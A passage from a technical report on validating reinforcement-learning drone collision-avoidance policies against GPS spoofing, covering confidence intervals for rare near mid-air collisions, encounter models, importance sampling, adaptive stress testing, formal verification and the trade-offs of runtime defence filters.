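The unweighted average of the 16 cells is 30, which suggests that the policy removes 70% of the risk. An average weighted by how often each situation occurs could be close to 2, because most encounters involve no attack. In two cells, however, the policy removes only 10% of the risk, and readers can't see this from either average. An attacker may also be able to choose the situation, for example by targeting drones near an aircraft that is known not to respond, so weights based on ordinary traffic may not apply.

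The report should print the whole matrix, with the number of encounters in each cell, and state the worst cell's result in the same sentence as any average. The worst of 16 uncertain results is probably partly due to chance, so the evaluator should repeat that cell with new encounters and publish both results. An evaluator who can't test all 16 cells should at least test the row in which both drones are deceived and the column in which the neighbour doesn't respond.

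In larger traffic simulations, the columns can show the share of neighbours that respond, for example all, half or none. The middle value is worth testing even if both extremes look safe, because a drone among mixed neighbours can't tell which will give way. Each cell then needs separate counts of NMACs that involve a deceived drone, NMACs among the other drones, and flights that didn't arrive.

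## Running enough tests and searching for rare failures

When a policy prevents nearly every near mid-air collision (NMAC), an evaluator sees too few in testing to estimate their rate precisely. Zongo and Wei's best result with their defence was one NMAC in 100 episodes, and a repeat test could easily produce none or three. To support a safety claim, an evaluator has to work out which true rates are compatible with such a count. Ordinary runs may also never produce the rarest failures, so the evaluator needs other ways to find them.

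### What a few near misses can show

If NMACs occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When a test should produce μ NMACs on average, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

The upper limit of the usual 95% confidence interval for μ is the value at which the probability of the observed count or fewer is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the value at which the probability of the observed count or more is 2.5%. For one NMAC, the limits solve e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025 and 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives 5.57 and 0.025. One NMAC in 100 episodes is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100 episodes.

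The table applies the same calculation to four of Zongo and Wei's results.

| Setting | NMACs in 100 episodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best result with the defence | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| No defence, no attack | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| Defence, no attack | 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 |
| No defence, full attack | 67 | 52 to 85 |

The damage from the attack is far too large to be due to chance. The rise from 2 to 8 NMACs when the defence runs on clean data is less certain. If the true rates were equal, ten NMACs would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time.

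When a test records no NMACs, the upper limit on the rate is simpler to calculate. The probability of seeing no events when μ are expected is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is 3.0. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n hours or episodes without an event, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Zongo and colleagues also used 100 episodes per setting, so even if their "near zero" counts were exactly zero, the true rate could be as high as 3 NMACs per 100 episodes. At roughly 9 flight hours per episode, 100 episodes are about 900 hours, so a count of zero would exclude only rates above 3.3 per 1,000 hours.

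Supporting an illustrative target of one NMAC per ten million flight hours would require about 30 million hours without an NMAC, or 3.3 million episodes for a single combination of attack, traffic density and neighbour behaviour. In real flight, 1,000 drones flying eight hours a day would take ten years to accumulate those hours. If one NMAC occurred, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours. Even a policy ten times safer than the target would have at least one NMAC in 30 million hours about a quarter of the time, and so fail the test by chance.

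### Near misses that come in clusters

These formulas assume that NMACs are independent. In dense traffic, one deceived drone may pass too close to several neighbours, so NMACs tend to come in groups. Suppose 100 episodes contain 20 NMACs. These could be spread across 20 episodes or concentrated in two, with ten in each. The average is 0.20 per episode either way, but the estimate is much less certain in the second case because all the NMACs come from only two episodes.

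The standard error measures this uncertainty. It is the standard deviation across episodes divided by the square root of the number of episodes. Here it is 0.04 if the NMACs are spread out and 0.14 if they fall in two episodes. The second case would need about twelve times as many episodes to match the precision of the first.

Clustering weakens the rule of three as well. If 100 independent episodes contain no NMACs, fewer than 3% of episodes should contain any. But if each episode with an NMAC contains ten, the average could be as high as 0.3 NMACs per episode, or 33 per 1,000 flight hours, which is ten times the limit calculated from the flight hours alone.

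An evaluator can allow for clustering by resampling whole episodes, which means drawing 100 episodes at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and calculating their average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives an approximate confidence interval. The method is unreliable when only two or three episodes contain an NMAC, and only more runs will fix that.

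The standard deviation measures how much single episodes differ, so it is not a confidence interval for the average. In the spread-out example it is 0.40, and it would still be about 0.40 after 10,000 episodes, while the standard error would fall from 0.04 to 0.004. A graph of the average plus or minus one standard deviation therefore makes a large test look as uncertain as a small one, and the caption should specify which measure is plotted.

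*Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports standard errors, so readers can check its comparisons. In its heaviest traffic, one avoidance system had 92.3 ± 6.4 NMACs per 1,000 flight hours, against 85.5 ± 0.9 with no system. The gap is only about one standard error of the difference, so the system's higher rate could easily be due to chance.

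### Differences between training runs

Training also involves chance. A network starts from random values and learns from random traffic, so two networks trained in the same way can differ in safety. Testing one network over more episodes gives a more precise estimate of its safety, but doesn't show how another network trained in the same way would perform.

In a hypothetical example, five networks trained by the same method have 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 NMACs in 100 episodes each. Pooling all 500 episodes gives an average of 4 per 100, with an interval of about 2.4 to 6.2. Treating each network as one observation widens the interval to between zero and about 9.6, because one network is much worse than the others.

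The appropriate interval depends on the claim. An operator who will fly one particular network needs many runs with that network. Researchers who claim that a training method is safer need several networks from each method. If they pick the best of five networks, they should test that network again on new episodes.

### Comparing policies on the same traffic

An evaluator can make a comparison more precise without adding runs by testing both policies with the same random seeds. Suppose each policy flies the same 1,000 episodes. Policy A has an NMAC in 30 of them and policy B in 20. If the episodes were unrelated, this difference would be only 1.4 times its standard error. The matched results are more informative:

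| | B has an NMAC | B has none |
|---|---|---|
| A has an NMAC | 18 | 12 |
| A has none | 2 | 968 |

The policies differed in only 14 episodes, and A did worse in 12 of them. If they were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. This calculation is an exact form of McNemar's test, which EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) uses to compare TCAS with ACAS Xa.

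Matching two runs by seed works less well in long episodes, where the runs diverge. It can also fail if departures, sensor errors and the policy's random actions all draw from one stream of random numbers, because a single extra draw shifts every draw after it. Giving each source of randomness its own stream prevents this.

Even matched comparisons can require many encounters. The number needed grows with the square of the desired z-score, which is the difference between the systems divided by its standard error. In an example from EUROCONTROL, 50,000 encounters give a z-score of 1.2, or 88.5% confidence, and reaching 99% would take about 188,000. At high altitude, where TCAS and an early ACAS X would both have almost no NMACs, EUROCONTROL estimates that a conclusive comparison would need about 420 million encounters.

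### Encounter models

Most simulated flight hours contain no danger, so aviation engineers usually skip them. They use an encounter model, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airspace Encounter Models Overview* describes as a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. The model generates short, realistic encounters, and the engineers use these to calculate a risk ratio.

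*Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe* (Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues, 2022) presents the European model, which uses more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries. The model's software first samples the situation at closest approach, including the miss distances, speeds and angle between the flight paths. It then builds both paths backwards and forwards from that moment, one second at a time. Where the radar data included an instruction from a collision avoidance system, the researchers removed its effect, because otherwise the encounters would already contain some of the avoidance that the test should measure.

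One shortcut in this model would not suit learned drone policies. In the version for testing TCAS and ACAS Xa, the researchers treated every horizontal miss below 0.5 nautical miles (926 m) as if it were within 500 ft (152 m), since only luck had kept the aircraft further apart. This works because both systems tell pilots only to climb or descend. A policy that changes speed alters the horizontal miss distance, so it needs test encounters in which that distance is realistic.

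Encounter results become a rate per flight hour only after weighting. If encounters of type j occur λⱼ times per flight hour, and a share pⱼ of them end in an NMAC, then

NMACs per flight hour = Σ λⱼpⱼ

Suppose a drone has two crossings per flight hour, each with a 0.1% chance of an NMAC, and one merge every ten hours, with a 1% chance. The NMAC rate is 2 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.003 per hour, or 3 per 1,000 hours. An evaluator who simulated equal numbers of both types and didn't weight the results by how often each type occurs would get nearly 12 per 1,000 hours.

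Models of crewed aircraft give more weight to pairs with a high relative speed, but drone traffic lacks the data for such weights. Weinert, Edwards and colleagues, in *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, found no public collection of long-range drone flights, so they generated routes from maps of features such as waterways and power lines. Because the distribution of relative speeds was also unknown, they had to either weight all encounters equally or estimate the speeds from simulated flights.

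They also assumed that the two aircraft move independently before avoidance begins. MIT Lincoln Laboratory justifies this assumption for small drones by noting that no widely used traffic service coordinated them as of October 2019. Delivery drones that share depots and routes are less independent. An attack on every satellite receiver in an area makes their movements more correlated still, and a model that samples the two flights separately would not capture this correlation.

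### Thirty billion flight hours

In the European validation of ACAS Xa, EUROCONTROL simulated nine million safety encounters, equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The encounters typically last 70 seconds and contain only about 175,000 hours of simulated time, because the model leaves out the uneventful flying in between. Running the encounters with different equipment and pilot behaviour took about 140 million simulations and three months on cloud computers.

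Without collision avoidance, the weighted encounters produced 3,835 NMACs. TCAS left about 4.9% of that risk and ACAS Xa left between 3.7% and 4.2%. When both aircraft were equipped, the two systems did not differ significantly overall, but ACAS Xa was significantly worse between 5,000 and 13,500 ft (1.5 and 4.1 km). EUROCONTROL could detect this because it simulated about 50 times as many NMACs for that altitude layer as its share of the traffic justified, then scaled the results back. EUROCONTROL traced the problem mainly to encounters in which one aircraft climbs or descends after another.

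Thirty billion hours is a thousand times the 30 million in the illustrative target, but more runs can't fill some gaps in the evidence. The model contains only pairs of aircraft, and it can generate millions of familiar encounters without producing a kind that the radar never recorded. EUROCONTROL warns that a single unmodelled "black swan" could dominate the remaining risk.

For spoofing, the most important gap is in sensor-side testing. EUROCONTROL used the equivalent of billions of flight hours to test the part of ACAS Xa that chooses the advice, but the part that tracks other aircraft had only tens of thousands of hours of testing, often from flight trials. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a fault would exclude only fault rates above one per 10,000 hours. Stroeve makes a similar criticism of validation studies in general, which have used large sets of encounters but considered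 sensor errors only to a limited extent.

### Importance sampling

EUROCONTROL's extra runs in one altitude layer are a simple way to concentrate on dangerous cases. Importance sampling generalises this. The evaluator makes dangerous encounters more common in the test than in real traffic, then gives each one a smaller weight. The estimated probability of an NMAC per encounter is

P = (1/n) Σ Iᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

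where n is the number of simulated encounters and Iᵢ is 1 if encounter i ends in an NMAC and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of drawing that encounter is p(xᵢ) in real traffic and q(xᵢ) in the test.

Suppose that in one crossing out of 1,000 both drones would arrive within a second of each other, and that a fifth of these near-ties end in an NMAC. Other crossings almost never do. An ordinary sample of 10,000 crossings would contain about ten near-ties and two NMACs, with a 14% chance of no NMACs at all. The evaluator instead makes half of the sample near-ties:

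| | Share of real traffic | Share of test | Weight | NMACs in the test | Weighted NMACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Other crossings | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 2 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per 10,000 crossings, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about five million crossings to reach the same precision. Dean and colleagues use multipliers of up to 1,000 in a version of the European model for remotely piloted aircraft to produce more encounters with small miss distances.

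With these weights, one NMAC among the other crossings would count almost as much as all 1,000 in the near-ties and would nearly double the estimate. If the test never includes a dangerous kind of encounter, the estimate leaves out its risk without any warning. Spoofing makes such an omission more likely because a false position can turn a harmless pass into an NMAC, so an evaluator who chooses the dangerous encounters from runs without spoofing may concentrate on the wrong ones. A trial run with the attack can show where its NMACs occur, but the final test should still include some encounters of every kind.

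### Letting an algorithm search for failures

Importance sampling requires some idea of which conditions are dangerous, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for them automatically. A learning algorithm controls whatever is random in the simulator, such as sensor noise or a pilot's reactions, and learns which choices lead to an NMAC. The method needs no access to the inside of the avoidance system, so it suits neural networks, whose internal calculations are hard to interpret. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, the simulator only has to offer some basic controls, detect the event and let the algorithm control the randomness.

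The algorithm should prefer likely failures to freak accidents. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the version for ACAS X chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generators. Every step adds the logarithm of the probability of what happened, so the total score of a run that ends in an NMAC is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

where T is the number of steps. A run without an NMAC gets an infinitely bad score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A failure that needs ten events with a probability of one half each, about 1 in 1,000 overall, therefore scores better than one that needs three events of 1 in 100 each, or one in a million.

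NASA used this method on a prototype of ACAS sXu, the collision avoidance system for small drones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues searched for near misses under the 50 by 15 ft definition for small drones. Near misses are so rare that experts often need to direct random testing toward suspected weaknesses, which is a drawback for independent testers looking for unexpected problems. The researchers replaced an earlier tree-search method with proximal policy optimization, which Zongo and colleagues also use to train their drones, and found that it searched much better. They varied how the aircraft moved and whether they coordinated, found many near misses and sorted them into categories. The study gives developers failures to examine, but it doesn't estimate how often the prototype would fail, and the final system may behave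 differently.

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) describes a search in a setting closer to learned multi-drone policies. In simulations of airliners on two crossing routes, a learned policy controlled the speed of some aircraft, while the search controlled others and tried to cause conflicts. The search could also look for dangerous environment settings, with or without dangerous manoeuvres. For the aircraft it controlled, its reward depended only on distance and was highest when one came within 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) of another aircraft. Because this reward does not account for how likely a manoeuvre is, the search can find failures that require a neighbour to fly in ways no ordinary pilot would. All aircraft received accurate data, so the experiment tested hostile neighbours but not spoofing.

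To test spoofing, an evaluator could let the search choose when a false position starts to drift and in which direction. Unlike a gradient-based attack, this search optimises a whole sequence of false positions. The score should include the probabilities of wind and ordinary sensor noise, but not of the attacker's choices, which are deliberate. The evaluator should limit those choices to what the assumed attacker could do, and report the result as the most likely failure given such an attack.

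It also helps to search for failures that the attack causes. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, presents a version of adaptive stress testing for comparing two systems. An evaluator could instead run one policy twice with the same randomness, once with false data and once without, and reward the search only for encounters in which the attacked run alone has an NMAC.

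### A failure found, a probable failure and no failure found

Researchers and readers of such tests often confuse finding that a failure can occur, finding which failures are most likely, and searching without finding a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) distinguishes the first two.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A search found a failure | The failure can happen in this simulator | How often it happens |
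| Random or weighted runs show that a failure is probable | An estimated rate, with an interval | Whether the simulated traffic and attack are realistic |
| A search found no failure | This search did not reach one | Whether one exists |

The score of the most likely failure a search finds doesn't give the overall failure rate. That exact sequence of events might have a probability of one in a trillion, but if a billion similar, equally likely sequences also end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the total probability is one in 1,000. The evaluator can estimate this total by using importance sampling on encounters like the one the search found.

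The rule of three doesn't apply when a search finds no failures, because the search algorithm selects its runs rather than sampling traffic at random. The evaluator can check the search by adding a known fault to a copy of the policy. If the search misses that fault, finding no others is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

### What a formal proof adds

Testing covers a finite number of cases, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for all inputs within stated limits. For a learned policy, the property might be that the network always slows the drone down when an intruder is close ahead, whatever the other inputs are.

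As an illustration, suppose a very simple network considers only the apparent distance d to one neighbour, in metres, and slows down whenever

max(0, 250 − d) − 40

is above zero. It then slows down at every apparent distance below 210 m. What this guarantees about the true distance depends on the largest error the sensors can have:

| Largest error in the distance | The network always slows down at true distances below |
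|---|---|
| 0 m | 210 m |
| 60 m | 150 m |
| 120 m | 90 m |

Opposite 60 m shifts can cause a 120 m error, and with that error the guarantee covers only distances that already count as an NMAC under the 100 m definition. All three rows use the same network, so the usefulness of the proof depends entirely on the assumption about the sensors.

Real networks are much harder to verify. The one in Zongo and colleagues' study has 36 inputs, and the drone picks each action at random, using the probabilities the network outputs, so a proof would have to establish a minimum probability of slowing down. Guo and colleagues say that formal methods can't work with networks trained by deep reinforcement learning because the mathematical models become too complex. That claim seems too strong, since they also cite work that combined stress testing with neural network verification to validate controllers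 that use images.

Even if a network is proven to choose the right action, proving that the drones stay apart takes a reachability analysis, which calculates every position they could reach over time. This analysis needs limits on the drones' speed and acceleration, delays and how neighbours behave. Its sensor assumptions must cover missing and invented aircraft as well as wrong positions, and each additional drone adds more combinations to check.

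A proof doesn't establish how likely its assumptions are to hold. If the proof assumes position errors of at most 60 m and an attacker causes one of 80 m, it guarantees nothing about what the drone does next. An operator who relies on the proof therefore needs evidence that errors stay within 60 m, and that evidence has to come from a sensor the same attacker can't deceive.

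## Judging whether a defence makes traffic safer

A defence can reduce near mid-air collisions (NMACs) under attack and still make traffic less safe overall, because it also affects flights that nobody attacks. An evaluator has to measure both effects and decide how much weight to give each.

### What to measure besides NMACs under attack

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Safety without an attack | NMACs with the defence switched on and accurate data |
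| False alarms | Alarms per flight hour when nobody is attacking |
| Missed detections | Share of attacks with no alarm before the closest approach |
| Detection delay | Seconds from the first false data to the alarm |
| Override rate | Share of decisions in which the defence changes the policy's action |
| Flight time | Average duration of a completed flight |
| Throughput | Flights completed per hour |

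False alarms can look rare if the evaluator reports them per check. A detector that checks the data once a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of checks would average 3.6 false alarms per flight hour, and 39% of 500-second delivery flights would have at least one. A less sensitive detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks, so the evaluator should report the rates of false alarms and missed attacks at several sensitivity settings.

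How much a detection delay matters depends on the time left before the next encounter. A 10-second delay is harmless if that encounter is a minute away, but in an 18-second approach to a crossing it leaves only 8 seconds to react. When an attack makes the position drift slowly, the delay also depends on the smallest error the detector can pick up. With a 30 m threshold and a drift of 1 m/s, the alarm comes 30 seconds after the attack begins.

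Flight time and throughput belong in the table because grounding every drone would prevent every NMAC.

### Two defences built on one worst case

Zongo and Wei compared two defences that work during flight and require no retraining. They added each to a policy trained only on accurate data, so any improvement comes from the defence and not from robust training.

Both defences start by estimating how dangerous the true traffic situation could be. In the study's blending attack, each reported number is within Rκ of its true value, where R is the attack strength and κ is the largest error allowed. The drone doesn't know R, so the operator chooses an assumed strength, R_max. At R_max = 0.7, each position coordinate could be wrong by up to 42 m and each speed by up to 1.4 m/s.

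The software then moves both drones of a pair towards each other by that amount:

p_A* = p_A − δ sign(r)

p_B* = p_B + δ sign(r)

Here p_A and p_B are the reported positions, r = p_A − p_B, and δ is 42 m. The formulas apply to the east-west and north-south axes separately, so the apparent separation on each axis shrinks by 84 m. The software also adjusts the two speeds so that the drones approach each other as fast as possible, but does not change the headings.

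Like the closed-form perturbation, this formula can overshoot. Two drones reported 100 m apart east-west and 5 m apart north-south could really be 16 m apart, but the formula gives 81 m. It also covers only one pair at a time. A drone between two neighbours would have to move in opposite directions to be closest to each, and Zongo and Wei don't explain how they combine such cases.

### The barrier condition and the two algorithms

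The action filter uses a control barrier function, a formula that scores how safe a state is and restricts the controller to actions that keep the score high enough. For two drones the score is

h = (|r|² − D²) + α (r · v)

where D is the protected distance of 100 m and v is the velocity of one drone relative to the other. The first part is positive when the drones are more than 100 m apart. The second part is negative while they approach each other, and α, measured in seconds, sets how much the approach counts. The barrier condition is

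h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

With γ = 0.2, the score h may fall by at most 20% per second. This γ is not the discount factor used in training. If h starts at zero or above and every step meets the condition, h never becomes negative. Engineers call this forward invariance.

The action filter works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action based on the reported observation, which may be false.
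2. The filter computes the worst-case state and its score h.
3. For each of the three actions (slow down, hold speed, speed up), it predicts h one second later, assuming that the neighbour keeps its speed.
4. It keeps the actions that meet the condition and picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. If none qualifies, it picks the action with the highest predicted h.

The observation filter is shorter. It computes the same worst-case state and writes those positions and speeds into the observation. The drone then carries out whatever action the policy chooses.

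To illustrate the action filter, suppose the worst-case state has drones A and B each 250 m from a right-angled crossing, both flying towards it at 20 m/s. With α = 5 seconds, h is 65,000, so it must not fall below 52,000 in the next second.

| Action of A | Predicted h | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 53,700 | Yes |
| Hold speed | 49,800 | No |
| Speed up | 46,000 | No |

If the policy proposes holding speed, the filter makes A slow down. But B runs the same filter, so B slows down too, and the drones are still on course to reach the crossing together. The filter looks only one second ahead, so it doesn't detect that one drone has to go first.

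### What the comparison found

Zongo and Wei tested 21 attack strengths and five values of R_max, with 100 episodes for each setting. With the action filter, NMAC counts and minimum separations were statistically indistinguishable from those of the unprotected policy at every R_max. The filter seldom changed the policy's action up to R_max = 0.7. At R_max = 1.0, it changed nearly every action when the attack was weak, without making the drones safer.

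The observation filter helped greatly, provided that R_max was suitable. At R_max = 0.1 it corrected too little, and NMACs remained frequent from R = 0.25 upwards. At R_max = 1.0 it corrected too much and caused extra NMACs on accurate data. The published table uses R_max = 0.7:

| Attack strength R | NMACs per episode, unfiltered | NMACs per episode, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
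| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean given in the study | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Under attack, the mean number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) fell by about 90%, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 m to 375 m. Without an attack, however, NMACs rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. Zongo and Wei attribute this rise to the cautious correction, which makes the policy's inputs indicate dangers that don't exist.

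The printed means presumably cover all 21 strengths, since the six rows shown average 0.27 and 0.035 instead. Either way, the means weight all strengths equally, so they don't estimate the rate in real traffic. R_max = 0.7 was the best of the five values tried, so its results need confirming on new episodes.

Zongo and Wei didn't measure flight time or throughput, but the larger separations suggest that traffic became less efficient. If the spacing on a busy route grew in the same proportion, from 250 m to 375 m, a third fewer drones could use it per hour at the same speed. They also measured overrides only for the action filter. The equivalent for the observation filter would be how often the correction changes the policy's action, which is easy to record by running the policy on both the original and corrected observations.

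### Why one filter worked and the other didn't

Zongo and Wei attribute the gap to a difference in time horizons. The barrier condition covers one second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds. Overriding one action can break such a sequence, whereas correcting the observation keeps it intact and starts it from a more cautious estimate of the traffic.

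Their tests of α support this. The observation filter did about equally well with α at 1, 5, 10 and 20 seconds, but the action filter got worse as α grew, and at 20 seconds it did worse than no filter. The formula for h shows why such a large value causes trouble. For two drones on a right-angled collision course at 20 m/s, h turns negative at a separation of 193 m when α is 5 seconds, but at 583 m when α is 20 seconds. Drones detect each other at 500 m, so with α at 20 seconds, h is already negative when they do.

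The explanation is less convincing where the action filter rarely changed an action, because it can't have disrupted much there. A simpler cause may be that the policy decides from the false observation under the action filter, but from the corrected one under the observation filter. A third version that gives the policy the corrected observation and then checks its action would separate the two causes.

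The observation filter may also work mainly by undoing this particular attack. If an attacker who makes aircraft look farther apart uses the full limit on both axes, the reported separation on each axis is 120R metres too large. The filter subtracts 84 m, so at R = 0.7 it cancels the error exactly and the policy receives the true positions. After filtering, the separation on each axis is 84 m too small at R = 0, 6 m too large at R = 0.75 and 36 m too large at R = 1. This would explain why NMACs were most frequent at the two ends of the range, where the remaining error is large, and rare in the middle.

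Zongo and Wei list several limits. An attacker who could falsify headings might defeat the filter by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing. R_max must be at least as large as the real R, and they suggest setting R_max between 0.7 and 1.0 among tall buildings and between 0.4 and 0.5 in suburbs. The policy has to respond sensibly to corrected observations that may differ from anything in its training. They compared the filters only with an unprotected policy, not with other runtime defences. They have not yet combined the observation filter with a policy trained on false data, though they expect the two to complement each other.

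### The case for action filtering

Action filtering has an advantage that a lower NMAC count can't replace, because its guarantee comes from the barrier condition and doesn't depend on what the network has learned. A regulator who demands proof that a system respects a constraint could examine that condition, and the proof would still hold after the network was updated. The observation filter is only as safe as the policy behind it, so each new version of the policy needs new tests. Zongo and Wei accept that this may justify action filtering where certification requires a formal safety case.

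They also don't conclude that barrier functions fail in general. They wrote theirs by hand and added it to a finished policy that could choose among only three coarse actions. In other work, researchers have trained the barrier and the policy together with better results, although those methods assume accurate data.

Despite the guarantee, NMACs continued at about the unprotected rate in the simulations. An action that met the condition was almost always available. If the filter always took one, pairs that started on the safe side of the barrier should have stayed there and had no NMACs, so some assumption behind the guarantee must have failed. The neighbour may have changed speed, the formula may have missed the true worst case, or pairs may have met with h already negative. The developer should log which assumption failed in each NMAC before a regulator relies on the proof.

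### The break-even share of attacked episodes

The observation filter adds 0.06 NMACs to an episode without an attack and removes many more from an episode with one. Whether it helps overall depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of episodes is under attack, then

average NMACs per episode = (1 − q) × clean rate + q × attacked rate

If there are several kinds of attack, each has its own share of episodes and its own rate. If episodes differ in length, the shares should be shares of flight hours instead.

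The filter breaks even when the NMACs it adds equal those it removes:

(1 − q) × 0.06 = q × (unfiltered attacked rate − filtered attacked rate)

At R = 0.25 the filter removes 0.19 − 0.02 = 0.17 NMACs per attacked episode, so q = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.17), or 26%. The other strengths give:

| Attack strength R | NMACs removed per attacked episode | Break-even share of attacked episodes |
|---|---|---|
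| 0.25 | 0.17 | 26% |
| 0.35 | 0.18 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 21% |
| 1.00 | 0.59 | 9% |

If attacks are rarer than this, leaving the filter on all the time causes more NMACs than it prevents. For example, if 1% of episodes are under the strongest attack, the average is 0.027 NMACs per episode without the filter and 0.08 with it.

These percentages are based on very few events. The 0.06 difference in every row comes from about eight NMACs with the filter and two without it, in 100 episodes each. Its 95% interval is roughly zero to 0.12. If everything else is held fixed, the break-even share could be anywhere from 0 to 42% at R = 0.25 and from 0 to 17% at R = 1. The four filtered results between R = 0.25 and 0.75 add up to only about five NMACs in 400 episodes. Even these counts are approximate, since the 98% reduction the study reports at R = 0.75 would mean half an NMAC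 in 100 episodes.

Running many more clean episodes would be the most efficient way to narrow the range, because every row uses the clean difference. With 2,000 clean episodes for each version and the same rates, the interval for that difference would shrink to about 0.05 to 0.07.

### Switching the defence on only when needed

An operator could avoid most of the harm the filter does in clean episodes by activating it only after an alarm. Whether this works depends on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in 5% of clean episodes and misses 10% of attacks, and each alarm switches the filter on for the whole episode. If 1% of episodes are under the strongest attack, the average is 0.024 NMACs per episode, slightly better than the 0.027 without any defence. Most alarms would still be false, with about 50 false alarms and 9 genuine ones in 1,000 episodes. A crew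 that learns to ignore alarms may ignore the genuine ones too.

This calculation ignores detection delay, and the main experiment on forged Remote ID broadcasts uses a short, fixed delay. Webb and colleagues forced the alert at five seconds, always for the correct aircraft, because earlier work had shown that the detector's timing depends heavily on where the drones are. The results therefore can't show how often the detector would miss the spoofer, how late it would react or how often it would wrongly flag a legitimate drone.

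The delay alone could remove much of the defence's benefit. With 16 honest drones, near misses with the spoofer fell from 2.2 to 0.23 per run. If the alert came halfway through the 120 seconds and near misses were spread evenly over time, there would be about 1.2 per run, which is about half the improvement. A wrong accusation would also make the other drones steer around an honest neighbour's estimated position. An evaluator can measure the effect of imperfect detection by repeating the forced-alert runs with the real detector and comparing the results.

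### How often interference happens

The exposure formula needs a value for q, and airlines have the most data. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airline trade association IATA, gives 39.9 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures come from data that aircraft record automatically, so they don't depend on pilots filing reports. But signal losses are typical of jamming, and IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing.

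This figure is not comparable with the break-even shares, although it implies that at most 5.7% of flights had a loss, less than the 9% at which the filter breaks even under the strongest attack. It describes a different kind of aircraft and mostly a different kind of interference, and a flight with one loss may have had good data for the rest of the journey.

Other figures count other things:

| Figure | What it counts |
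|---|---|
| Spoofing up 193% from 2023 to 2025, jamming up 67% | Incidents that airlines reported, not divided by the number of flights |
| About 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025 | Reports known to the European regulator |
| About 900 flights a day | Flights that a tracking service finds to be affected |
| 510 cases from January to May 2026 | Interference recorded in Latvian airspace |

The percentages in the first row come from IATA's (2026) release of its annual safety report and may partly reflect a greater willingness to report. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which relays an Aviation Week article, gives the figure of 6,000 incidents and adds that actual occurrences may be 50 times as frequent as reports, which would make 300,000. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* attributes the estimate of 900 flights a day, or about 330,000 a year, to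 the founder of the company behind GPSwise, a tracker that relies on networks of ADS-B receivers. Applying IATA's rate of signal losses to all 38.7 million airline flights in 2025 would give 2.2 million losses, almost seven times as many.

Interference also varies widely by place and time, so a worldwide average is a poor guide to conditions in one city. Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 cases in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии стало меньше помех GPS, но проблема по-прежнему остаётся масштабной* (2026), and the 510 cases in early 2026 were 4.5% fewer than a year before. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, ranks the worst-affected regions each week, and Ankara and the Emirates topped a recent list.

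None of these figures measures the exposure of delivery drones. An airliner at 11 km has line of sight to ground transmitters up to roughly 400 km away, while a drone at 100 m has line of sight only to those within about 40 km. Buildings may shelter the drone further, but it may also fly close to a small transmitter that no airliner would detect. Attackers' motives may differ too. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from the association of air traffic service providers, describes civil operators as affected but not directly targeted, and Hunt notes that the usual targets are drones and missiles. None of the counts includes forged Remote ID messages, because these do not alter satellite signals.

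Regulators seem to know little about how often drones encounter interference. Britain's CAA has surveyed drone operators about their satellite navigation problems. In the United States, GAO found that the FAA lacks continuous monitoring and can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. Until operators log interference on drone flights, an evaluator should treat q as unknown and publish the break-even share, so that each operator can compare it with local conditions.

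### Attackers who choose their moment

Even a good record of past interference might mislead, because an attacker chooses when to strike. The exposure formula assumes that attacks affect a certain share of flights, regardless of how much harm they could do. An attacker who wants a collision would wait for heavy traffic, when each attacked hour produces more NMACs. A low q would then understate the risk, even if it were the correct share of attacked hours.

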